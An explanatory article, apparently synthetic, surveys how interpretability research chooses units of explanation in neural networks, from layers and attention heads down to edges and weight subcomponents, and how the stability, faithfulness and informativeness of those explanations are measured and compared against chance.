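# Granularity and Stability in Explanations of Neural Networks

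## Units of explanation and how their stability is measured

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. A network learns its millions or billions of parameters from data, and nobody decides in advance what each one is for. An explanation therefore assigns a role to some part of the network or its input, called the *unit* of the explanation. For example, the unit might be a layer that recalls a fact or a word that led to the answer. Units range from the entire model down to one connection among tens of thousands. *Granularity* is how small the units are, from coarse (a few large units) to fine (many small ones).

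Fine units can offer more detail, but they tend to change when someone repeats the analysis with another random seed, data sample or prompt wording. It is then hard to tell whether the first result described the network or only that run. Some researchers would therefore explain networks in coarse units, which are more stable. Others keep the fine units, because coarse ones leave too much unexplained, and work on the instability. Still others would choose the units to suit the question. Judging between these approaches requires some vocabulary and a little arithmetic, because the usual measure of agreement is high for large selections of units even when the selections are random.

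### From the whole model to one connection

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the output of the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. Much of the research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, because it is small enough to analyze in detail.

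The coarsest unit is the whole model. At this level, the explanation is just that the model produced the output, which is true of every output.

The next unit is the layer. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the units used in causal studies of networks, points out that layers are so few that even a slow method can test them all. But a layer does many things at once, and knowing that it matters doesn't show how it encodes or uses the information. The survey concludes that layers have "little explanatory power" and serve best as a starting point.

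The residual stream carries one vector per token position through all the layers. Every attention block and MLP takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it. The stream is more a running total than a stage of processing, but an explanation can still name it as a unit, such as "the residual stream after layer 6".

An attention block consists of several attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each head separately determines which earlier positions to draw on. Heads and MLP blocks together are the model's *components*, and GPT-2 small has 156 of them: 144 heads and 12 MLPs. A head is a much more specific unit than a layer, but most heads still have no single function. Mueller and colleagues also note that when an experimenter disables one head, others sometimes compensate.

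Each MLP contains neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small, and each neuron holds one number. Neurons are the smallest units that the architecture itself supplies. Their drawback is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A likely reason is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a *direction*, a weighted combination of many neurons, rather than its own neuron.

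To find such directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. An *SAE feature* is one learned direction, together with the activation that measures how strongly it is present. Unlike heads and neurons, which are part of the model, SAE features come from a separate training run that begins at a random starting point, and a second run yields a second list. To compare the two runs, researchers must first match the features in one list to those in the other.

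The last unit is the *edge*, a connection by which one component reads what another has written to the residual stream. There are many edges because every component reads the sum of everything before it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 in GPT-2 small. A head in the last layer has 144 possible sources and reads each through three separate inputs, so that head alone has 432 edges. The number depends on the model's layout, not its parameter count. For Pythia, a family of open language models, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) lists 80,581 edges in the version with 410 million parameters but only 10,009 in the version with one billion, which has fewer layers and heads.

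The units do not fit neatly on a single scale from coarse to fine. An edge carries a whole vector, so in that sense it is bigger than a neuron. It counts as fine because there are very many edges and each describes only a narrow relation, such as one attention head taking input from another.

### How a unit gets its role

Attribution means scoring how much something contributed to an output. Input attribution scores *input features*, such as pixels, words or the columns of a table. A common method multiplies the difference between a feature's actual value and a neutral baseline by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that value. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) observe in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that a fast method for scoring edges inside a model uses essentially the same formula, so input attribution and edge scoring share some problems.

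Patching is slower and more direct. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which should be followed by *are*, and "The key on the cabinet", which should be followed by *is*. Makou and colleagues describe three passes through the model. The first runs the plural prompt (the clean input) and stores every activation. The second runs the singular prompt (the corrupted input). The third reruns one of the prompts with a single component's activation replaced by its activation from the other, and the rest of the computation proceeds as usual. If putting a head's singular activation into the plural run moves the prediction from *are* toward *is*, that head was carrying information about number. Swapping in this direction tests whether the component is necessary for the behavior. The reverse swap, a clean activation in a corrupted run, tests whether the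 component is sufficient to restore it.

Setting an activation to zero can break the model for reasons unrelated to the component's role, because activations are seldom zero in normal operation. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) makes this objection to several earlier attempts to locate a language region in models. Replacing the activation with its value from another real input avoids the problem.

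An analyst can patch each edge or component and keep those with large effects. The result is a *circuit*, a subset of the model's units and connections that the analyst claims carries out one behavior. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so most studies estimate the effects from gradients instead of testing them exactly.

### What changes between two runs

*Stability* is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter is changed. A stability measurement means little unless we know what was changed.

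One way to measure stability is to vary the seed of the analysis, the number that fixes its random choices. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports such a test on image classifiers, which ran the analysis with 40 independent seeds for each of 100 image classes and measured the overlap between every pair of runs. The model and task stayed the same, and only the draw of 1,000 random deletion masks changed between runs. In Mahale's experiment, however, the seed selects which prompts enter the sample, so the apparent randomness in the method is actually variation in the data, as Mahale says.

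The second option is to vary the data sample explicitly. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the old one with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others drop out. One can also generate new prompts of the same type. Rewording the prompts while keeping the task the same is a different kind of change, as is altering the method's settings, such as the rule for averaging scores or the threshold for keeping an edge.

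Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, compared several of these on circuits in three language models. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the share of all selected edges that two circuits have in common. Average overlap was 0.56 under the bootstrap, 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. The averages cover slightly different tasks because the team did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. Changing the settings could reduce overlap much further. On a task about completing a range of years, one defensible configuration gave a circuit with an overlap of only 0.086 with the reference circuit for that model. Reporting only one of these numbers as the stability of circuits would therefore leave out most of this variation.

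Deciding which changes "should not matter" is also a judgment. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) finds that a better way of scoring edges reduces the variation between data samples, which suggests that part of that variation was noise in the method. The paper attributes the variation between wordings to the model, which it says uses different circuits for different sentence templates. If that is right, an explanation should change with the wording, and a method that gave the same circuit every time would be wrong.

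The most drastic change is to retrain the model. A copy trained with the same architecture and data but a new random start may perform equally well with its parts in different places, so that the third head in one copy does what the seventh does in another. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, therefore match heads across copies. They run 100 prompts through two copies, compare each head's attention pattern with that of every head in the same layer of the other copy, and keep the score of the best match. They then average the scores over all the retrained copies. In an eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The residual stream was considerably more stable than the heads. An explanation of one trained model can be correct even if no retrained copy shares it, but stability under retraining helps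 show whether the explanation holds for the architecture and training data in general.

### Overlap, faithfulness and informativeness

For two sets of units A and B, the Jaccard index is the number of shared members divided by the number of members of either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), and some papers call it intersection over union.

In a model with 10 MLP layers of 100 neurons each, two runs of an analysis might each select 20 neurons, all of them in layers 4 and 7, with 5 neurons appearing in both selections. The union has 20 + 20 − 5 = 35 members, so the neuron Jaccard index is 5/35, or 0.14. If the same results are described by layer, both selections consist of layers 4 and 7, and the index rises to 1 only because the description is coarser. Those two layers contain 200 neurons, of which 165 appear in neither selection.

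A perfect Jaccard index also doesn't show that either run's explanation is correct, because the index compares the explanations only with each other, not with the model. Hanna and colleagues compared two edge-scoring methods whose circuits both overlapped heavily with reference circuits from causal tests. They found that one method's circuits were nonetheless more faithful, and concluded that "measuring overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness".

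*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. For circuits the test is an extension of patching: run the clean prompt, but give every connection outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt. If the circuit really does the work, the output should hardly move. Normalized faithfulness puts this on a common scale:

F = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score)

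F is the circuit's change in output divided by the full model's change. Suppose the score is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones, and the full model scores 0.6 on "The keys on the cabinet" and −0.4 on the singular version, a change of 1.0. If the score is 0.45 when only the circuit receives clean activations, the change from −0.4 is 0.85, so F is 0.85. Hanna and colleagues required at least this value of a circuit in their 2025 comparison of ten language tasks. F can also exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer.

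The ratio F is unreliable when its denominator is small, because if the full model barely reacts to the difference between the prompts, a trivial error in the circuit becomes an enormous error in F. For one prompt, Wu and colleagues found that F was only 0.27 away from its ideal value of 1 with a 31-edge circuit, but around 80 away with a larger circuit. They attribute such extreme values to the normalization, not to a failure of the circuit. The result also depends on which connections the test keeps. Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges that the search selected, from source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component where a selected edge begins. Source-level evaluation therefore gives a circuit credit for connections that the search had discarded.

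*Informativeness* is how many rival accounts of the model an explanation rules out, and neither of the other measures captures it. The explanation "the whole model does it" rules out none, yet its Jaccard index is 1 because it is the same in every run, and its normalized faithfulness is exactly 1 by construction.

In the example with 10 layers, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 neurons out of 1,000. The claim that all 20 lie in layers 4 and 7 cuts this to about 1.6 × 10²⁷. A full list of the neurons would leave only one possibility, but the two runs give different lists. Runs also have fewer ways to differ when the claim is coarse. If a claim can take only two values, two runs will differ at most about half the time, however erratic the method is. With twelve possible values, the maximum is 92%. Mahale compares the measured rate of disagreement with this limit.

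### Why raw overlap misleads

Suppose each of two runs selects a fraction p of the units purely at random. A given unit lands in both selections with probability p², and in at least one of them with probability 2p − p². Divide the first by the second and the expected Jaccard index comes to about

p / (2 − p)

*Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) proves the general form, in which the two selections may differ in size. The paper applies it to ecology, including data on which bird species live on which islands of Vanuatu. Two species that each live on almost every island will share most of their islands even if they have nothing to do with each other.

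The formula gives 0.54 for p = 0.7 and 0.005 for p = 0.01. A measured overlap of 0.5 is therefore slightly worse than guessing when p = 0.7 and a hundred times better when p = 0.01.

Coarse units raise p, the share of the model that a circuit includes, because a circuit that needs one edge out of a head must include the whole head when the units are components. In the ten-task comparison by Hanna and colleagues, the average circuit for each task included between 0.7% and 3% of the edges. With components as the units, circuits included about 25% of the model. Random selections of those sizes would overlap by 0.004 to 0.015 for edges and by 0.14 for components. Finer units do not always lower p, however. When the same team used neurons, the circuits' share of the model was closer to that of the component circuits than to that of the edge circuits, so p has to be looked up in each case.

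In an extreme case from GPT-2 small, 1,000 edges drawn at random from 32,491 (about 3%) touch all 156 components, according to Mahale. Two such draws share hardly any edges (the expected index is 0.016), but comparing only the components they touch would show perfect agreement.

This is a problem for fixed standards. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index under the bootstrap is above 0.8. That threshold is demanding for a circuit containing only a few percent of the model's edges, but a method that randomly selected nine out of every ten layers would exceed it. Matching has a milder version of the same problem, because having more candidates raises the best match's score by chance. When Bali and colleagues let a head match any head in the model instead of only those in its own layer, the scores rose slightly for this reason.

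Chung and colleagues correct for chance by subtracting the expected index from the measured one. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) divides by the expected index instead, which can reverse a ranking. Across seeds, circuits for a task about code documentation overlapped by 0.76, which is 45 times what random subsets of the same sizes would give. Circuits for a task about working out who receives an object overlapped by only 0.53, but that is 205 times chance. Division has its own bias, because the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the chance value. At p = 0.7 even perfect agreement is less than twice chance, while at p = 0.01 it is 199 times chance. A fairer scale for comparing unit sizes is (J − chance) / (1 − chance), which is 0 for random agreement and 1 for perfect agreement whatever the units.

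All of these corrections depend on the definition of "random". In the 10-layer example, 20 neurons out of 1,000 is a fraction of 0.02, so chance would give an overlap of 0.01, and the measured 0.14 is 14 times that. But both runs selected neurons from layers 4 and 7, and much of the overlap comes from that shared choice of layers. Two random picks of 20 from the 200 neurons in those layers would share 2 on average, for an index of about 0.05, and the measured overlap is less than three times that.

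## The case for explaining models in coarse units

One response to unstable explanations is that researchers have chosen the wrong units. On this view, neurons and edges are details that could easily have been different, and an explanation should describe the larger patterns that remain when those details change. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, defends this view against *mechanistic interpretability*, the effort to reverse-engineer networks into neurons and circuits. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also co-wrote the 2023 paper that set out the main alternative to mechanistic interpretability.

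### Working from the top down

The essay starts from the claim that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists rarely study such systems part by part. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behavior neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott take their rule from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann: "Operate at the level of most invariances". An invariance is something that stays the same when other things change, as air pressure does when two molecules trade places. Training a neural network with a new random seed would be a comparable change of detail.

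Advocates of coarse units also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave things out. The weights of a large model take up terabytes, while a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Short explanations also tend to omit rare cases, where risks often arise. But this argument counts against any short explanation, including coarse ones, which leave out even more. It is also weaker against circuits, because a circuit is supposed to explain only one behavior.

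The essay criticizes the field's record partly because its findings are unstable. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that carried out one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those parts did worse. Another team found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared on a different dataset.

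Hendrycks and Hiscott emphasize that models often behave much as before after researchers remove entire layers. They conclude that individual components offer far less insight than the organization between them. The finding is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because layers are themselves coarse units, and a model that works without one also gives us reason to doubt explanations in terms of layers. The model may also keep working because other parts compensate, as attention heads sometimes do, in which case the removed part could still have had a definite role.

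### Representations as units

As an alternative, the essay recommends *representation engineering*, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) presented in *Representation Engineering* as a top-down approach to transparency. They borrowed a contrast from neuroscience between the "Sherringtonian" view, which explains thought by the connections between individual neurons, and the "Hopfieldian" view, which explains it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Mechanistic interpretability resembles the first, and representation engineering follows the second.

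In the basic method, the researcher writes a template that asks the model to consider how much of some concept, such as truthfulness, a text contains. The researcher fills the template with many different texts, records the model's activations on each one, and fits a linear model to the activations. This yields a direction called a *reading vector*. The position of a new activation along this direction indicates how strongly the concept is present, and changing the activations can push the model toward or away from the concept. By increasing honesty this way, Zou and colleagues raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the unmodified model.

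Later work has kept this outline. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes the same two stages, reading and control, and focuses on activity "across a global population of neurons". *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on how models predict emotions, still divides interpretability methods into bottom-up and top-down.

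A reading vector, like an SAE feature, is a single direction in activation space. It is coarse because the researcher picks one broad concept in advance and looks for one direction to represent it, while an SAE returns a long list of directions that someone must then interpret. But the result depends on the researcher's choices. Zou and colleagues call the design of the texts and template critical for reliable reading, so a top-down explanation isn't necessarily stable when the wording changes.

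### What survives further training and a new seed

The most direct evidence for the coarse view comes from research on attention heads and neurons. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia is useful for this because its developers released 154 snapshots of each model, taken over 300 billion tokens of training. The team studied four simple tasks, focusing on one in which the model must identify who receives an object. For example, it should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with *Mary*.

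At the end of training, the version with 160 million parameters solves this in three steps:

1. Induction heads, which detect repeated patterns, pick up that *John* has already appeared.
2. A second group of heads uses that information to direct the last group toward the other name.
3. "Name-mover" heads attend to *Mary* and copy it to the end of the sentence, while "copy suppression" heads make the repeated name less likely.

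The heads that did this work changed during training. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. As heads lost a function, others took it over, and the model kept solving the task.

Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. At each snapshot, they patched the heads responsible for a step and measured the effect on the answer. They divided this by the effect of patching every component that could have influenced the same point in the computation. A ratio of 100% would mean the step depended entirely on the patched heads. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy suppression heads. They did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed function. The larger models had similar ratios, although their circuits also used a type of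 head that the smaller model's circuit lacked. These results come from one model family and from tasks that small models can do. The team thinks harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, may well show different trends.

Following one model through training doesn't show what a different seed would have produced. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compared nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Trott studied a very simple kind of attention head, which attends from each token to the one just before it. He calculated the average share of each head's attention that went to the preceding token, then tracked the highest-scoring head in each model.

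The timing was very consistent. The highest score rose steeply at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, and one curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The heads' locations were less consistent. In the smallest model, these heads formed in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others. Some of this difference comes from the measurement, because taking the maximum over all heads discards their locations. Trott also notes that the study measured only where heads attend and did not test what they contribute to the predictions.

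Neurons recur much less often. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium. The copies of each model differed only in their random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four. For each neuron, they averaged the highest correlations found in the four other copies. Since the best of thousands of matches will look good by chance, they then subtracted the best correlation that random mixtures of a layer's neurons could achieve. They counted a neuron as universal if the remainder exceeded 0.5. In the copy of GPT-2 medium that they examined, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

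A lower cutoff would have counted more neurons as matching across copies, and Gurnee and colleagues say that no principled cutoff exists. They still take the result as evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for most of what a network does. Although most neurons had no close counterpart in another copy, the mix of neuron types at each depth was predictable. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the probability of a group of related tokens, such as years, become more common after about the halfway point. Near the end, neurons that lower the probability of such groups largely replace them. Five Pythia models showed much the same pattern.

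### How well attention heads match across copies

Heads are larger than neurons and smaller than layers, and Bali and colleagues have studied them on the largest scale. They trained 1,210 models, covering 26 versions of a GPT-like model. Twenty-four of the versions cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLPs or no MLPs, and two training algorithms, with 50 copies of each. The other two are GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, trained with each algorithm, with 5 copies of each.

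A head's stability score is its average similarity to its best match in each of the other copies. Similarity is the cosine between the two heads' attention patterns, which is 1 if they distribute their attention identically and 0 if they never attend to the same tokens.

Stability was high in the early layers, dipped in the middle and recovered toward the end. In the models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through. The gap between the most and least stable layers widened as models got deeper, and longer prompts lowered stability, especially in the middle layers. Disabling heads one at a time showed that the less stable heads tended to matter more in later layers, although the correlations were small and noisy.

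The training algorithm also affected stability. AdamW, which steadily shrinks a model's weights during training, produced clearly more stable heads in the deeper models than plain Adam did, with almost no change in how well the models predicted text. Some of the instability therefore comes from how the models are trained, and developers could reduce it by using AdamW.

A weakness of the score is that several heads can be matched to the same head in another copy, so a head surrounded by near-duplicates can easily get a good match. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbors, while those in the middle are the most distinctive. Part of the stability measured in early and late layers may therefore be due to redundancy.

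The residual stream, the only larger unit in the study, scored as more stable than the attention heads. But the team used different measures for the two. For the heads, they used cosine similarity between attention patterns. For the residual stream, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether prompts that produce similar activations in one copy of the model also do so in another. The two measures are not on a common scale, and the paper warns that CKA can mislead. The result favors the larger unit, but the size of its advantage is unclear.

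### Whether coarse descriptions recur because they are vague

A vague enough description will fit every copy of a model. Tigges and colleagues, for example, counted a head as filling a role if it scored above 10% on a test for that role and disabling it hurt performance. Some head will usually meet such a low threshold. Their patching ratios are better evidence for the three-step account. If the heads that passed the test had carried little of the effect, the ratios would have fallen when the heads changed. The ratios stayed above about 50%, though other parts of the model may still produce much of the effect.

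A newer result strengthens the objection. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) measured how much attention each head gives each token in a document, weighted by how much the head writes from that token. For 67 models from different developers, they summed these numbers over heads to get the total attention each token receives, and over tokens to get each head's share of the model's attention.

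The totals per token were very similar across models. On average, a model's ranking of the tokens had a correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models, compared with 0.02 when the consensus came from a different document. The shares per head were almost constant within a model, with a correlation of 0.99 between two halves of the documents. Between models with different architectures, the correlation was only 0.37, even after the team grouped the heads into ten bands by depth.

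The models' attention totals agree largely because they reflect what the models predict, which is already similar. Maiorca and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, two models with nearly the same next-token predictions must also be sensitive to the same input tokens. In their experiments, total attention roughly tracks this sensitivity. They also measured the sensitivity of Mamba and RWKV, two kinds of language model that have no attention, and found that it matched the 67 models' attention totals about as well as a transformer's sensitivity did. In the terms introduced earlier, the totals are stable but not very informative about how each model arrives at its predictions, so their agreement is less than ideal support for coarse units.

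### Role and location

Another objection is that coarse units don't always recur across training runs. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons, yet heads in the middle layers often lack a close match in other runs. The number of heads that do a task can also vary. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer to a task. A set qualified if replacing its outputs with those from a prompt that had a different answer made the model switch to that answer more than 90% of the time. Across ten training runs of one language model, all with comparable accuracy, the smallest set contained one head in some runs, two in others and at least three in the rest. It had one head in a run with 99% accuracy and five in a run with 97%.

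The cutoff exaggerates some of these differences. In a smaller network that the same team followed through training, the required set shrank from four units to three only because the best set of three had risen just above 90%. A gap between one head and five is harder to explain this way.

Swapping two heads in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the model computes. Nothing in training therefore ties a job to a particular position, so a head's place within its layer should not recur from one copy of a model to another. The same is true of neurons. Layers have a fixed order, and jobs recur more consistently at the same layer than at the same position within it. When Bali and colleagues let each head match any head in the other copy, most best matches came from the same depth, though in the middle of the model many came from neighboring layers.

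A *role* is stable if some head in each copy does a certain job, such as copying the recipient's name to the end of the sentence, while its *location* is stable if the same head, or at least the same layer, does that job each time. Trott treats function and position as separate ways circuits can correspond, along with when they develop, how they relate to other parts, and their geometry. Two circuits must at least share a function to count as the same.

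The evidence is fairly good for stable roles, at least for simple tasks, but mixed for stable locations. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) does report a few "universal heads" in similar positions across all the Llama models it covers and two Qwen models. They are usually among the last heads of the first or second layer, and disabling them often makes the output repetitive or degenerate. However, developers sometimes make one model in a family by cutting down another, so a shared position may be inherited rather than learned independently.

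Role claims are less specific than location claims, but they are still informative. If Pythia-160m has one name mover, knowing only its role leaves 144 heads to choose from, knowing its layer leaves 12, and knowing its location leaves one. Even without a location, the role claim excludes other algorithms, such as one that only suppresses the wrong name. Role claims can also describe very small units, since even a single neuron can have a stable role. Gurnee and colleagues found recurring neurons that each respond to a single letter of the alphabet, covering 18 of the 26 letters.

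The evidence therefore supports describing models by role more clearly than describing them in large parts. But someone who has to monitor or edit a particular model needs to know which component currently performs the role, as well as the role itself. In Pythia-160m, a monitor attached to head 6 of layer 4 would have stopped detecting name-copying at about 30 billion tokens of training, even though the model still produced the name "Mary".

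## The case for explaining models in fine units

An attention head may have several functions at once, which is a problem for a monitor attached to it even if those functions never change. Supporters of fine units think this is the normal case. Engineers chose the layers, heads and neurons before training, and nothing in training gives each exactly one function. An explanation in those units therefore lumps different functions together. On this view, the parts that perform each function may be smaller than a head, extend across several heads, or both.

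### Why the architecture may be the wrong guide

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review, treats interpretability as reverse engineering, which breaks a network into parts, proposes a function for each part and tests the proposals. If the parts chosen in the first step each mix several functions, the later steps can only describe those mixtures.

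Single neurons are often such mixtures, in brains as well as in artificial networks. Attention heads have the same problem, and researchers can also misjudge what a head contributes if they rely on where it attends. Some representations seem to span several layers, and experiments that edit one layer at a time suggest that a layer is too coarse a unit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) makes the same point about neurons and heads and extends it to individual parameters.

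This argument gives reasons to distrust the architectural units, but it doesn't show that a cleaner set of parts exists. The network could be just as tangled at every scale. The main reason to expect cleaner parts is a theory of how networks store information.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

*Superposition* means storing more concepts than there are dimensions, by letting the concepts' directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory. In the theory's basic model, the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present.

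A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles. Suppose a network must record three concepts there: whether a text is in French, mentions a dog or contains a digit. It can space them 120 degrees apart:

- French: (1, 0)
- dog: (−0.5, 0.87)
- digit: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can read a concept by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that concept's direction. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5, so each concept disturbs the readings of the other two, an effect called *interference*.

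| Concepts present | Activation vector | French reading | Dog reading | Digit reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| French and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is present, the interference is negative, and a network can remove it by setting negative readings to zero, as many networks already do. When two are present, both readings fall to half their proper size, and when all three are present, the information is lost. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the concepts are rare. If each appears independently in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts that contain any of them contain more than one.

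If the two coordinates are neurons, the first has the value −0.5 for both a dog and a digit, so its value doesn't distinguish them. The second also responds to both, but with opposite signs. Even if the three directions were rotated, every neuron would respond to at least two of the concepts, because a neuron's axis can be at right angles to at most one of the directions. Each concept still has its own direction.

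A neuron with several meanings doesn't prove that a network uses superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation can have the same effect. If two concepts lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the concepts don't interfere with each other. This makes little difference to the choice of unit, because directions, unlike individual neurons, separate the concepts in either case.

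### One head, different signals

Mixing functions together matters only if it hides differences someone would want to know about. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found such a difference in the task of naming who receives an object, using ACC++, a tracing method that explains why a head attends from one token to another.

The strength of that attention depends on a score, which the head computes by multiplying the two tokens' vectors with a matrix of its own. ACC++ splits this matrix into pairs of directions, and then works backward through the model:

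1. Take the output of every earlier component and measure how much of it lies along each direction. Each pairing of a component with a direction is a candidate *signal*.
2. Estimate how much each candidate adds to the head's attention on the chosen token.
3. Remove the largest contributors one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the head to attend there.
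4. Repeat the process for the earlier heads that sent those signals.

A signal is finer than an edge because an edge carries a whole vector, while most signals use a single direction. In GPT-2 small, the average circuit for this task has 154 signals.

In some prompts, the recipient's name comes first, as when Justin and Daniel are working and Daniel gives a snack to Justin. In the others, it comes second, as when Jack and Kelly go to the garden and Jack gives a basketball to Kelly. The circuits for GPT-2 small formed two distinct clusters, one for each order.

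Head 9 in layer 9 is a name mover in both clusters, but the signals it receives in each have negative cosine similarity, meaning they point in partly opposite directions. When the recipient comes second, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic labeler described as "second item in a parallel pair", which causes the name mover to attend to "Kelly". When the recipient comes first, that signal would pick out the wrong name, and the circuit instead relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

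An explanation that names only the head would be the same for these two cases. Yet removing the "second item" signal should damage the answers for one word order and have little effect on the other. The result also supports Wu and colleagues' view that some of the variation between wordings comes from the model, not the method.

The team found a similar pattern across languages. In mGPT, a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same components, but some signals were specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, although the comparison covered only six pairs of languages.

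The evidence that the signals differ is stronger than the evidence for what they mean. A language model wrote the labels, and another model call judged them. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the labels fit their signals better than chance, but in the larger Gemma-2 2B only 31% did. The negative similarity doesn't depend on the labels, but it comes from comparing only one representative circuit per cluster. Pythia-160M also behaved differently, with many small clusters that followed the surface wording more than the order of the names.

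Knowing the head's role isn't enough to predict what will make the head fail. A supporter of coarse units can fairly reply that the role stayed the same throughout, and knowing the role may be enough for someone who only wants to know which part supplies the name.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

If heads and neurons are the wrong parts, researchers need a way to find better ones. They can use sparse autoencoders to look for them in activations, but activations are the results of a computation rather than the machinery that performs it. They can also use *transcoders*, which are wider and simpler networks trained to imitate an MLP. An explanation of the transcoder may not apply to the MLP, which could reach the same output in another way.

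Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split up the model's weights themselves. Much of the team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Lucius Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey also co-wrote the 2025 review. Their method has four steps, which a single training run carries out together:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, plus a small remainder. Each simple matrix, called a *subcomponent*, measures how far its input points along one direction and writes a proportional amount of another. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.
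2. Train a second network to give every subcomponent an importance score from 0 to 1 at each token position.
3. Weaken the unimportant subcomponents in many different combinations, and penalize any change in the model's predictions. A subcomponent with score *g* can take any strength from *g* to 1, so one with a score of 1 must stay fully on, while one with a score of 0 may be on, off or anywhere between. Some combinations are random, and others come from a search for the most damaging one.
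4. Penalize high scores, so that few subcomponents count as important for any token. Add an extra penalty for subcomponents that are important very often, which discourages unrelated functions from sharing one.

The third step is meant to rule out misleading decompositions. Two subcomponents might cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one does. Or the method might create a separate subcomponent for every training text, which would reproduce the model's predictions perfectly while describing nothing inside it. Such a lookup table fails when the subcomponents for other texts switch on.

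The team decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 ended up in use, with an average of 205 active at each token position. Allowing half as many, or up to four times as many, barely changed the number in use, which is some evidence that this number reflects the model rather than the settings.

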